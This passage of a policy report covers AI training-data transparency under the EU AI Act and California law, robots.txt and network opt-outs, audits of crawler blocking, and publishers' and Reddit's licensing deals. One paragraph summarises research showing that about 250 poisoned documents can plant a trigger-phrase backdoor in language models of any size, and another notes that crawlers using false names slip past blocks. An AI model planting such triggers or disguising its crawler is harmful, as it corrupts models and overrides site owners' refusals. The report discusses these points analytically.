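Like Company could not show that its articles were in the training data, which weakened its training claim. Szpunar refers rightsholders who want to check on developers to the AI Act, which imposes two duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, which *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) takes to mean that rightsholders should be able to infer whether a developer used their work. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

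Early in 2025 the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, asked for clearer rules on who may opt out, when, where and with which technology (*European Copyright Society opinion on copyright and generative AI*, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025). Independent experts answered some of these questions in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published that July. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to obey robots.txt and other widely adopted opt-out signals, not to bypass paywalls, and to keep their crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They also agree to reduce the risk of infringing output and to name a contact for complaints.

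OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a copyright policy, but the code only encourages them to publish a summary of it. Most rightsholders therefore have to rely on the training-data summary.

### What the public summary reveals

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Every developer has to answer the same questions.

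| Part of the template | What the developer reports | What a rightsholder still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Company, model, release date, types of content, rough size, languages, latest date of collection | How much of the data came from any one source |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a description of the rest | Which works are in them |
| Licensed data | Whether the company has deals with rightsholders, and for which types of content | Who sold, what they sold and for how much |
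| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | Whether the supplier had the right to sell |
| Data from web crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by volume | Which pages the company took, and whether it took anything from smaller sites |
| User data | Whether the company used it, and from which services | Whether users had pasted in other people's work |
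| Synthetic data | Whether the company used it, and which models produced it | Whose work those models had learned from |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned material | Which items the company scanned |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the company honoured a particular opt-out |

The size question provides almost no useful information. For text, it offers three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3 and the Common Pile would both fall in the middle range, although one mix is about thirteen times the size of the other.

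Rightsholders can learn much more from the list of domains. A developer that crawls 5 million websites, for example, must name the 500,000 that supplied the most data. The owner of a listed site learns that the developer collected something from it, but not which pages or whether any of them survived filtering. Owners of the other 4.5 million sites can't tell from the list whether their sites were crawled. Smaller companies need to list only 5 per cent of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

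The list would not necessarily have helped Like Company. A regional site about Lake Balaton might be too small to appear on it. If a developer took the articles from Common Crawl, the summary could name that archive as a public dataset without naming the sites inside it. If another site had reposted an article, the list might name that site instead.

The question about licensed data requires just as little detail. A small publisher negotiating a license cannot use the summary to find out which competitors have licensed their data or what they charged, so it bargains with less information than the developer. The question about synthetic data is more useful for traceability. When a developer names the model that generated its training text, a researcher who finds an odd error can look for the same error in the earlier model.

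### Disclosure in California and the Transparency Index

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their datasets. They must give the sources or owners of the datasets, state whether they bought or licensed them, and disclose whether the data include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. The European template has no direct question about protected material, but for a model trained on the web the answer will almost always be yes, so an individual author learns nothing from it. AB 2013 does not require a list of domains, which makes it less useful than the European summary to someone who runs a website.

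In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics score leading AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in the previous year's edition to 40 in December 2025, though the two are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of their questions. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

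### The European Parliament's proposals

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 calling for stronger rules. Parliament asked the Commission to clarify the law and help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector, and it wanted the EU Intellectual Property Office to manage opt-outs as a trusted intermediary. It also called for full transparency about training data, backed by a rebuttable presumption of infringement. If a company failed to meet its disclosure duties, a court would presume infringement unless the company proved otherwise.

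The presumption would have mattered a great deal to Like Company, whose case on training stalled for lack of proof. It would also give developers more reason to keep detailed records, which now mainly help people who might sue them. Under the Parliament's proposal, a company without such records would struggle to defend itself.

A central opt-out office could also help when somebody reposts a work on another website. A robots.txt entry covers only the website it belongs to, but a register entry could cover the work. The register would have to recognise a work from its text or image, even in an edited copy, and someone would have to build and pay for it.

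The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation. A study for the Parliament had already recommended that lawmakers clarify or revise Article 4, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright*. The directive provides for a Commission review no sooner than June 2026, and that review is the obvious opportunity for changes to the opt-out.

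### Do opt-outs help creators or developers?

Under an opt-out, as Wolters Kluwer puts it, rightsholders choose between excluding their work and letting it be used without compensation. Opting out can lead to a sale only if losing the work would matter to the developer, which is unlikely for a single author. Jurcys and Fenwick cite critics who doubt that the system meaningfully improves individuals' position.

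Individuals also have trouble using the opt-out. Hutiri and colleagues point out that an artist cannot opt out every copy of a picture on the web, and often has no control over the robots.txt of the site where it appears. An objection made after training has no effect on the finished model. If a later model learns from that model's output, the artist's influence becomes untraceable. The team works for Sony AI, part of a group with large music and film catalogues, but these objections do not depend on who makes them.

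Where training rights do have value, the creator may not collect it. European Copyright Society (2025) describes publishers, producers and collecting societies competing to have authors sign over those rights so that they can license them to technology companies. A photographer who has signed such a contract may no longer be able to opt out.

The case for opt-outs is that they leave developers with most of the web. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that requiring a licence for every item would leave smaller countries without models that understand their own language and culture. Biga accepts that easier access for developers means less money for data owners, and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces.

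Lawenda's figures support the claim about availability, since few sites had opted out. Of the 3.4 million sites, 45,837 (1.3 per cent) had done so. The true figure is probably higher, because the lists came from Common Crawl and so miss sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, the rate was 4.3 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent on the Slovak list.

However, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest, so a count of websites is a poor measure of the effect on data quality. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31 per cent had opted out. Developers who respect opt-outs therefore keep nearly all the small sites but lose a substantial share of the large, professionally run ones. Lawenda did not ask the owners of small sites what they wanted. Some may not have heard of the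 opt-out, and others may want AI search tools to find them.

Platform defaults also affect which data developers can use. Shoptet's default setting opted thousands of Czech online shops out of AI training in a few weeks. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent. A developer building a Czech model would lose many product descriptions but keep most of the country's personal blogs. If a blogging platform chose the same default, the effect on the model could be much larger, and the bloggers might never notice that they had been opted out.

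## Websites that block AI crawlers

Most of the opt-outs Lawenda counted in Europe are lines in robots.txt, a format the engineer Martijn Koster devised in 1994 for the crawlers of that time. It is a crude way to refuse AI training, and some site owners now use stronger methods. News publishers refuse far more often than most other sites, so their refusals change both the mix and the amount of text that developers can collect.

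### How robots.txt works

A website's robots.txt file sits at a fixed address and contains groups of rules. Each group names one or more crawlers, then lists the parts of the site they may or may not visit. A newspaper might bar GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and allow all other crawlers through a group headed by an asterisk. Under the current standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler follows the group with its own name, or the asterisk group if there is none. A company that launches a crawler under a new name can therefore take everything until the newspaper updates its file. If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may fetch any page.

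Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a web server normally sends the same pages to a crawler that never opens the file. Major AI crawlers that promise to obey robots.txt generally do, according to research that Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao cite in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). But Hutiri and colleagues point to evidence that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, that many rarely check the file, and that some pose as bots with more access. In the European Union, a reservation of rights in robots.txt can have legal force, but it helps the owner only after the copying has happened.

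A site can use robots.txt to specify crawlers and page addresses, but not purposes. It can therefore allow search and refuse training only if a company uses separate names for the two. OpenAI does, with GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search in ChatGPT. Google offers the name Google-Extended, which has no crawler of its own. Googlebot still fetches the page, and Google checks robots.txt for Google-Extended before training its Gemini models on what it fetched. Each company decides whether to offer this choice. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues argued in their 2024 audit, *Consent in Crisis*, that a better protocol would let owners control how others use their pages rather than who may fetch them.

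Site owners also make mistakes when they list many crawlers by name. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 per cent of sites blocked "Anthropic-AI" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, 20 to 42 per cent of European sites that opt out by naming crawlers name only one company's crawlers. Some of these owners probably meant to refuse AI training altogether, so a developer that follows the file exactly may still use the work of people who object.

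### Network blocks and payment per page

A website can also refuse to send the page, either through its own server or through a company such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic between millions of sites and their visitors. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested news sites by requesting each home page under an ordinary name and then under the names of AI crawlers. About a quarter of the sites refused ClaudeBot. Only the name changed between requests, so a crawler using a false name would have got through many of these blocks.

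Network blocks do not appear in robots.txt, so audits that read only that file undercount refusals. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Settings that owners must find and switch on have much less effect. Lawenda found Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt on at most 2.1 per cent of the sites Cloudflare serves in each of the five countries.

Cloudflare also began a private test of pay-per-crawl in July 2025. When a participating crawler requests a page, the site replies with a price and the long-unused web status code 402, "payment required". The crawler can repeat the request and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site owner. The owner sets one price per request for the whole site and can let chosen crawlers in free. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt cannot state a price, and other projects are adding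 machine-readable licence terms to it. Pay-per-crawl could improve provenance, since a payment system has to record who bought which page, when and for how much. However, the record would identify the website, which may not own the text.

Developers who pay for each fetch also pay for pages they later filter out. At a tenth of a cent per page, the Olmo team's starting pool of 252.6 billion documents would have cost about $253 million. Only one in eighty reached the model, so each page used would have cost eight cents. A developer facing that bill would probably stop crawling the web broadly and buy from sites it already trusted. That would reduce junk, but it would also hurt small sites that no one has assessed.

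### A common signal for AI training

In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group to let site owners state separate preferences for different uses of their content. The group expected to finish that year. It asked for final comments in September, but the response was not what it had anticipated, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group moved its deadline to August 2026 and removed many of the contentious terms from its draft.

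That August, Keller and Thomson (2026) published a version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* with two categories. One covers training, defined as using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. The other covers search applications that direct people to the original page, but excludes summaries. A site that refuses training and allows search therefore expresses no preference about whether a chatbot may summarise its articles. Keller and Thomson note that the group has not agreed on any of this, and that recipients can choose whether to follow a preference. By late October the group was also working on a separate category for AI answers, according to a Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026).

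According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the last week of October 2026 that they would support a training opt-out written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the robots.txt format but puts a purpose where a crawler's name would go. A newspaper could bar training on its articles with one group of rules, and every participating company would apply it whatever its crawlers were called. Older crawlers would treat the entry as another bot's name and ignore it.

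The details differ between companies. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company will support the signal in the coming months and keep its existing controls. Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026) reports that Google's use of the signal will also cover retrieval for Gemini. Microsoft currently accepts two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as opt-outs from its AI uses, but will stop on 1 March 2027. Site owners who rely on those tags and miss the news will lose their opt-out.

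### How much of the web refuses

*Consent in Crisis* was the first large audit of these refusals over time. Longpre and colleagues took the 2,000 largest domains in each of three public training corpora derived from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), which came to 3,950 without duplicates. They added 10,000 chosen at random from the domains that all three corpora share, and used archived copies to follow each site's robots.txt from January 2016 to April 2024.

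When OpenAI announced GPTBot in mid-2023, fully blocked sites accounted for about 1 per cent of the tokens in the three corpora. By April 2024 they accounted for 5 to 7 per cent. Over the same period, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent among the largest domains, and from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent among news sites in that group. Forums and social media also restricted a lot of text. These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because the audit counted a site as blocked if it shut out any of several organisations. The largest C4 domains barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 per cent of their tokens, Google's AI training from 9.8 per cent and Google's search crawler from 1 per cent.

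Later studies used different samples, so their figures do not form a single trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6 per cent fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5 per cent blocked Common Crawl and 8.9 per cent used Google-Extended to refuse Gemini training. Fewer sites, around 6 per cent, blocked crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Some news outlets blocked every major AI crawler except the one run by a company they had a licensing deal with.

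Lawenda's much lower rates are based mostly on small sites and leave out many sites that block Common Crawl. Developers who build on that archive miss the same sites. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 47 sites used Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, which blocks Common Crawl, and 46 of them were missing from the archive's list. Developers may not notice the loss because the archive doesn't mark missing pages.

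### The sites that stay open

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared how often reputable news sites and misinformation sites block AI crawlers. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets for accuracy, they identified 3,299 reputable sites and 672 misinformation sites that were still running. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60 per cent of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 per cent in September 2023, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites.

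A simple calculation from their counts shows how this could change what a developer collects.

| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working sites | 3,299 | 672 | 17% |
| Sites that block no AI crawler | 1,391 | 627 | 31% |

The second row describes a developer that avoids every site that blocks at least one AI crawler. A developer that obeys only the rules for its own crawler loses less. If OpenAI skipped only the sites that name GPTBot, the misinformation share would be roughly 28 per cent.

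The starting share of 17 per cent depends on how the researchers chose their lists and does not describe the web as a whole, so the change in proportions is more useful. Blocking multiplied the number of misinformation sites per reputable site by about 2.2. If misinformation sites made up 1 per cent of some other pool, the same pattern of refusals would raise their share to about 2 per cent. These figures count sites, and a large newspaper has far more text than a typical conspiracy site, so the shift in tokens could be bigger. Filters could offset some of the shift if they screen for accuracy as well as style. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any company's training data, and the ratings lean towards English-language media.

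Deliberate poisoning of training data is a separate danger. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was nearly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The researchers did not study blocking, but their result suggests that it would have little effect on this kind of attack, because an attacker needs only a roughly fixed number of pages, which can be on any site that remains open to crawlers. Blocking seems more likely to matter for ordinary falsehoods, because the training data would contain fewer reliable pages that contradict them.

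### What it costs to obey

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of what is lost by excluding sites that block AI crawlers. The study removed every page whose site barred AI crawlers as of January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which cut the tokens by 8 per cent. It then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the filtered version.

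The model trained on the full data averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and the model trained on filtered data averaged 42.8. The two are practically level, because the filtered model's lead comes from a single test of common-sense reasoning, Winogrande, and without it the full-data model leads by 0.3 points. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered data, about another 4 per cent of the tokens, the average was 42.6. However, the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions written to mislead.

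The loss was so small partly because much of the *New York Times*'s text stayed in the data as copies on other sites. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive tokens with a page from the newspaper. After the filter removed the newspaper's own site, 0.267 per cent still did, mostly because other sites had republished its articles.

Specialist knowledge was harder to replace. In a second experiment, the team took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked pages on one subject. Adding the blocked medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on claims about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding the blocked news pages had no clear effect. The medical pages gave no consistent gain in a shorter version of the experiment,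 with 100 billion tokens in total, so the effect may depend on how much training the model has already had.

Fan and colleagues conclude that developers can obey robots.txt without much loss in model performance, and they recommend doing so. Their experiment supports this for general knowledge in small models, given the sites that blocked crawlers in January 2025. It can't show whether the same would hold for models hundreds of times larger, or if more specialist publishers blocked crawlers. The team also worked within the Swiss AI Initiative, which had committed to building a compliant model.

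That model, Apertus, was released in September 2025 by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt at the time of each crawl, so its old snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since opted out. The developers of Apertus say they applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to those earlier crawls. They also published their data-processing methods, so outsiders can check much of this. Apertus shows that the approach works at a much larger scale than the experiment did, but nobody trained a matching 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered data, so how much filtering reduces performance at that size is unknown.

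### When refusing Google means losing readers

A newspaper that blocks GPTBot loses few of its existing readers, but blocking Googlebot would remove it from Google search, on which many news sites depend for readers. Google also uses the pages Googlebot collects for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. Blocking Google-Extended does not keep pages out of these summaries. In 2025 a publisher could stay out of them by telling Google not to quote its pages, but that also removed the preview text from its ordinary search results. The problem is not limited to Google. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of the crawler requests that analysts could classify came from bots with mixed purposes.

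In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's monopoly case against Google that the company's search division could train on pages whose owners had refused AI training. Google could therefore use data for its search products that a competitor obeying the same refusals would have to leave out. Bloomberg reported that an internal document shown in court described a filter for such refusals that removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. That is half of the dataset, compared with 8 per cent in the Swiss experiment, which suggests that refusals matter far more for the text that a leading company most wants.

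The judge in that case, Amit Mehta, had already ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. In September 2025 he rejected the government's request that Google be required to let publishers refuse AI uses separately from search. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google the same month, arguing that Google makes publishers supply text for its summaries in order to appear in search.

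Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews, and out of the training of models used outside search, while staying in the search results. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse.

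Google called Penske's claims meritless and said that AI Overviews lead people to search more and discover more websites. It said the European investigation risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever. In response to the British proposal, it said it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of AI features in search, but warned that new controls must not break search or confuse users.

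Publishers depend on search traffic, which is one reason to doubt Szpunar's assumption that they can bargain with Google. This dependence also limits pay-per-crawl, because a site that tried to charge Googlebot could disappear from Google's results if Google declined to pay.

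## Private deals with news publishers and Reddit

A newspaper that needs to stay in Google's search results can still sell AI developers material that crawlers struggle to collect, such as a paywalled archive or a feed that delivers stories within minutes of publication. Almost all of these contracts are secret, so outsiders depend on announcements, companies' financial accounts and what employees tell reporters.

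### What a deal contains

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of AI deals and lawsuits in the news business. The examples below come from it.

| Term | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How long the deal lasts | Axios and OpenAI: three years |
| Payment | A flat fee, a payment per use, free AI services, or a mixture | Reach and Amazon: payment by usage |
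| Archive or live feed | Whether the developer gets old articles, new ones or both | Associated Press (AP) and OpenAI: an archive going back to 1985 |
| Training | Whether the articles may change the model's parameters | Axel Springer allows OpenAI to train; Le Monde does not allow Perplexity to |
| Retrieval and display | Whether the system may fetch articles to answer questions, and how much it may show | The Washington Post and OpenAI: summaries, quotes and links |
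| Attribution | Whether answers must credit and link to the publisher | Hearst and OpenAI: citations and direct links |
| Exclusivity | Whether the publisher may sell the same content to others | Informa and Microsoft: non-exclusive |
| Audit | Whether the publisher may check how the developer used its work | Announcements rarely mention it |

A publisher can sell rights to different material and uses separately. The Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI for training in 2023, agreed to supply Google's Gemini with real-time news in 2025, and reportedly sold Anthropic polling data for one election in November 2026.

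A deal can also give an AI developer both permission to use text and the text itself, which an opt-out cannot do. The *Financial Times* agreed in 2024 to give OpenAI its free and paywalled articles for training, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Informa, an academic and business publisher, negotiated limits on how much of its text Microsoft may reproduce word for word, which gives Microsoft a reason to check what its systems have memorised.

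Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI as exclusive and say that exclusivity raises the price. But News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, also sold Meta access to its content in March 2026, so any exclusivity must have been narrow or short-lived.

### What the companies disclosed and what reporters found

Most of the best-known prices come from journalists. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the figures for the deals made by News Corp, its parent company. Reuters reported the figure for Reddit's deal with Google, and the trade magazine Adweek broke the story about Anthropic and the AP.

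| Deal | What the companies disclosed | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | The total value of Reddit's data contracts, $203 million | About $60 million a year for Google's |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Which newspapers and websites it covers | More than $250 million over five years |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | Training, plus summaries and short excerpts in Amazon's products | $20–25 million a year |
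| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | That Meta is a partner | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Anthropic and the AP, 2026 | No comment on the record | Polling data for election night; no fee or length |

Little was public about Anthropic's deal with the AP, even though users who asked its chatbot Claude for the latest polling data on 3 November 2026 got answers credited to the AP. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Adweek learned of the contract from two unnamed people. Adweek's report did not state that the deal covered election results or the AP's archive.

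Meta's deal with Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *Wired*, also became known through two unnamed people. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites them as saying that the publisher's former chief executive revealed it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. The magazine group People Inc., another of Meta's partners, has disclosed slightly more about its contract, which it calls a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

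Reporters sometimes disagree about what a developer bought. Davies writes that Meta's December 2025 deals would bring publishers' content into its Llama model, while *Press Gazette* describes them as supplying real-time content to Meta's assistant. The articles may be in the training data if Davies is right, but may never enter it if the deals cover only retrieval. The companies' public statements do not settle the question.

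### Reddit's sale of its users' posts

Reddit hosts nearly 20 years of conversations, almost all written by unpaid users. Its terms of service let the company license those posts, so a developer needs one contract instead of millions. A deal with a platform can therefore supply the casual writing that the Comma models lacked and that a newspaper deal cannot provide.

Fortune (2024), citing Reddit's stock-market filing, reported that the company signed data contracts in January 2024 worth $203 million over two to three years, with at least $66.4 million due that year. If Google was paying about $60 million a year, its payments made up most of that minimum. Reddit signed with OpenAI later in 2024, but neither company published the price.

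These contracts are a small part of Reddit's business. Its "other revenue", which PPC Land describes as mainly data licensing, was $48 million of its $895 million total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Rijo's figures imply about $165 million in other revenue over the last four quarters.

Reddit pays its users none of this. If it shared the whole $165 million among its 130 million daily visitors, each would get about $1.27 a year. Payments that small would barely cover the cost of sending them, although a few prolific contributors might earn a worthwhile sum. Users probably lose more by having no say over who buys their posts or for what purpose. Many of them wrote their posts years before anyone was buying text to train chatbots, which weakens the usual defence that they get a free service in return.

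The contracts signed in January 2024 should expire between January 2026 and January 2027. Reddit's accounts show that it had $143.7 million still to come at the end of 2025, mostly from long-term content licences. Its shares fell 21 per cent on 31 July 2026, after it announced no new deals with its quarterly results. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit's executives also want chatbots to credit the site and send people to it. That traffic matters to Reddit because search engines were sending it fewer visitors in the autumn of 2026, and the company warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth by the end of the year. Google both buys Reddit's data and sends it the visitors who create that data, which weakens Reddit's position when the two negotiate.

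A direct feed from Reddit should be cleaner than a scraped copy of the site. According to Dolphin Research's notes on an investor call, Reddit says it removes anything it deems bot content before sharing data, though this depends on how well it recognises bots. The feed is less reliable as a record of who owns the content. *Press Gazette* points out that users paste news articles into their posts, so Reddit may be licensing journalism that it has no right to sell. A developer's records would then list Reddit as a properly licensed source and omit the newspaper.

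### Why new deals favour retrieval

Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast about media and AI, has logged 99 licensing deals. In 2024 the vast majority of new deals included training, he told The Media Copilot for *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). By September 2026 training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the actual decline may be smaller than it looks.

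One reason for the shift is that a model's parameters hold nothing from after its training data ends. Anthropic could not have trained Claude in advance on polling data from election night, so it had to fetch the numbers when users asked. Meta has a similar need as it brings its personal assistant, Muse, to new countries, where people ask about local news, sport and politics.

Developers may also doubt that they have to pay for training. In August 2026 media executives said Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans to license it. The first deal reported since then is for live data. In Europe, Advocate General Szpunar thought the law generally allowed training on open pages but saw more risk of infringement in chatbot answers, so a cautious developer there would also pay for retrieval first.

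Some developers already have publishers' older articles. Karen Rønde, who runs DPCMO, a collecting society for Danish news publishers, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that neither OpenAI nor Google disputes having trained on Danish articles, and that neither will pay for them. A publisher has little to withhold from a company that copied its archive years ago, except new articles.

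Retrieval also lets publishers sell through AI answers. Yelp, a local business review site, has a deal with OpenAI that includes a button for requesting a quote, so a search for a plumber can produce a paying customer. Kelly expects *The New York Times* to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI through a similar deal to sell subscriptions and recipes in ChatGPT. He also disagrees that developers have run out of training data.

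### What a citation can tell the reader

A chatbot that retrieves an article can link to it because it still has the article's address when it writes the answer. During training, an article changes millions or billions of parameters by tiny amounts, as do billions of other documents, and the finished model has no record of what it learned from each one.

A retrieval licence therefore makes some answers traceable without revealing anything about the training data. Suppose a reader asks why a council raised its parking charges and gets an answer that credits the local paper. The new price may come from the article and the explanation of how councils set charges may come from the model's parameters, but the link will look the same beside both.

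The link at least lets a reader check the claim. The *Chicago Tribune* and the publisher of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* allege that Perplexity, an AI search company, also credits them with things they never published. Few people will catch such errors, because only a third of those the Reuters Institute surveyed said they consistently click through to sources, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never do.

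Retrieval also handles corrections better than training does. If a newspaper corrects an article online, a system that fetches the page afterward should use the corrected version. A model trained on the original may keep repeating the error, and the publisher has no practical way of finding out whether it does.

### Two surveys of data deals

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, compiled 73 publicly known deals from 2016 to 2025. Twenty-six were for news, more than for images, academic publishing or material posted by users. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals. The prices of 57 deals are not public.

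The 16 deals with a price total $677.3 million, but that isn't the size of the market. The total includes only one year of Google's payments to Reddit but all five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp, and the News Corp payments alone make up 37 per cent of it. It also includes $72.8 million for a company that sells health data. Four of the 73 entries are in litigation, and some of those, such as the entry for *The New York Times* and OpenAI, are lawsuits with no agreement.

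Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the work, and the amount is public for only one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a higher share, 7 of 24. Their list concentrates on large deals with known terms and covers more music and video, where sellers often charge by the track or the minute and can see whose work they sold. It also includes a few items that are hardly licences, such as a $14.3 billion stake in the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the five deals on it that involve news or Reddit, only Le Monde's pays the writers. Its journalists won 25 per cent of the revenue through their union.

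Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort the ways of obtaining data into five types: paying per item, paying a fixed fee for access over a set period, paying for cleaning and labelling, commissioning new material, and using free public data. Free public data limits what anyone can charge for an ordinary substitute. Most large news deals use fixed fees. Jia and colleagues argue that such fees damage provenance, because a creator who will earn nothing more has no reason to keep records of consent or report misuse. This is plausible for a freelance writer, but a publisher with a renewal to negotiate has a reason to know what it supplied, although it may not need to know which of its journalists wrote it.

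Nobody keeps an official register of deals, so counts vary. *Platforms and Publishers* (Brown, 2025) listed 100 confirmed deals covering 704 news brands in February 2025, more than Kelly's log contained a year and a half later. Jia and colleagues warn that their list undercounts private contracts and leans towards large, American and English-language ones. Creators outside those groups may do better or worse than the survey suggests.

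### The publishers without a deal

OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more, according to Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google. A developer following OpenAI's approach gets professionally edited text in many languages while negotiating few deals. But for each country, that text reflects a single newsroom's choice of stories and often its politics. The effect on a model would depend on how much other text in that language its training data included, which may not be much for small languages.

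No Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI. DPCMO bargains for almost the entire Danish news industry, which prevents OpenAI from signing one newspaper and ignoring the rest, but the publishers have so far earned nothing from the company. DPCMO sued OpenAI in February 2026 after OpenAI declined to take part in mediation. The publishers did sign with ProRata, a small company that builds AI search from licensed content, to create a Danish chatbot.

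In Norway's Mímir experiment, newspapers and non-fiction improved models in a language with little other text. Private deals, by contrast, seem to direct the most money to text that has the most substitutes on the open web. The most valuable contracts involve large English-language groups because customers and lawsuits are concentrated in English-language markets.

Publisher size also affects access to deals within countries. Kelly describes a squeeze on mid-sized publishers, which lack the big groups' lawyers and, unlike small sites, are unwilling to accept visibility as compensation. Local papers tend to get deals only as part of a chain. Perplexity's contract with Gannett, for example, covers *USA Today* and more than 200 local titles, while an independent weekly in the same county as one of those titles would have to negotiate alone.

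### Do fixed fees favour rich developers?

A fixed fee is a heavier burden on smaller developers because they have fewer users to spread it across. If ten publishers each charged $50 million a year, a developer with 500 million users would pay $1 per user, and one with 5 million would pay $100. The smaller company could not recover that from subscriptions, so it would do without the content or use it without permission.

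However, publishers do not have to charge everyone the same price. Most licences are non-exclusive and supplying another copy costs almost nothing, so a publisher gains by selling to a start-up at whatever price the start-up can afford. Mistral, a French developer much smaller than OpenAI, has a multi-year deal for all of the news agency Agence France-Presse's text stories in six languages. Perplexity began by offering publishers a share of its advertising revenue instead of a large upfront payment.

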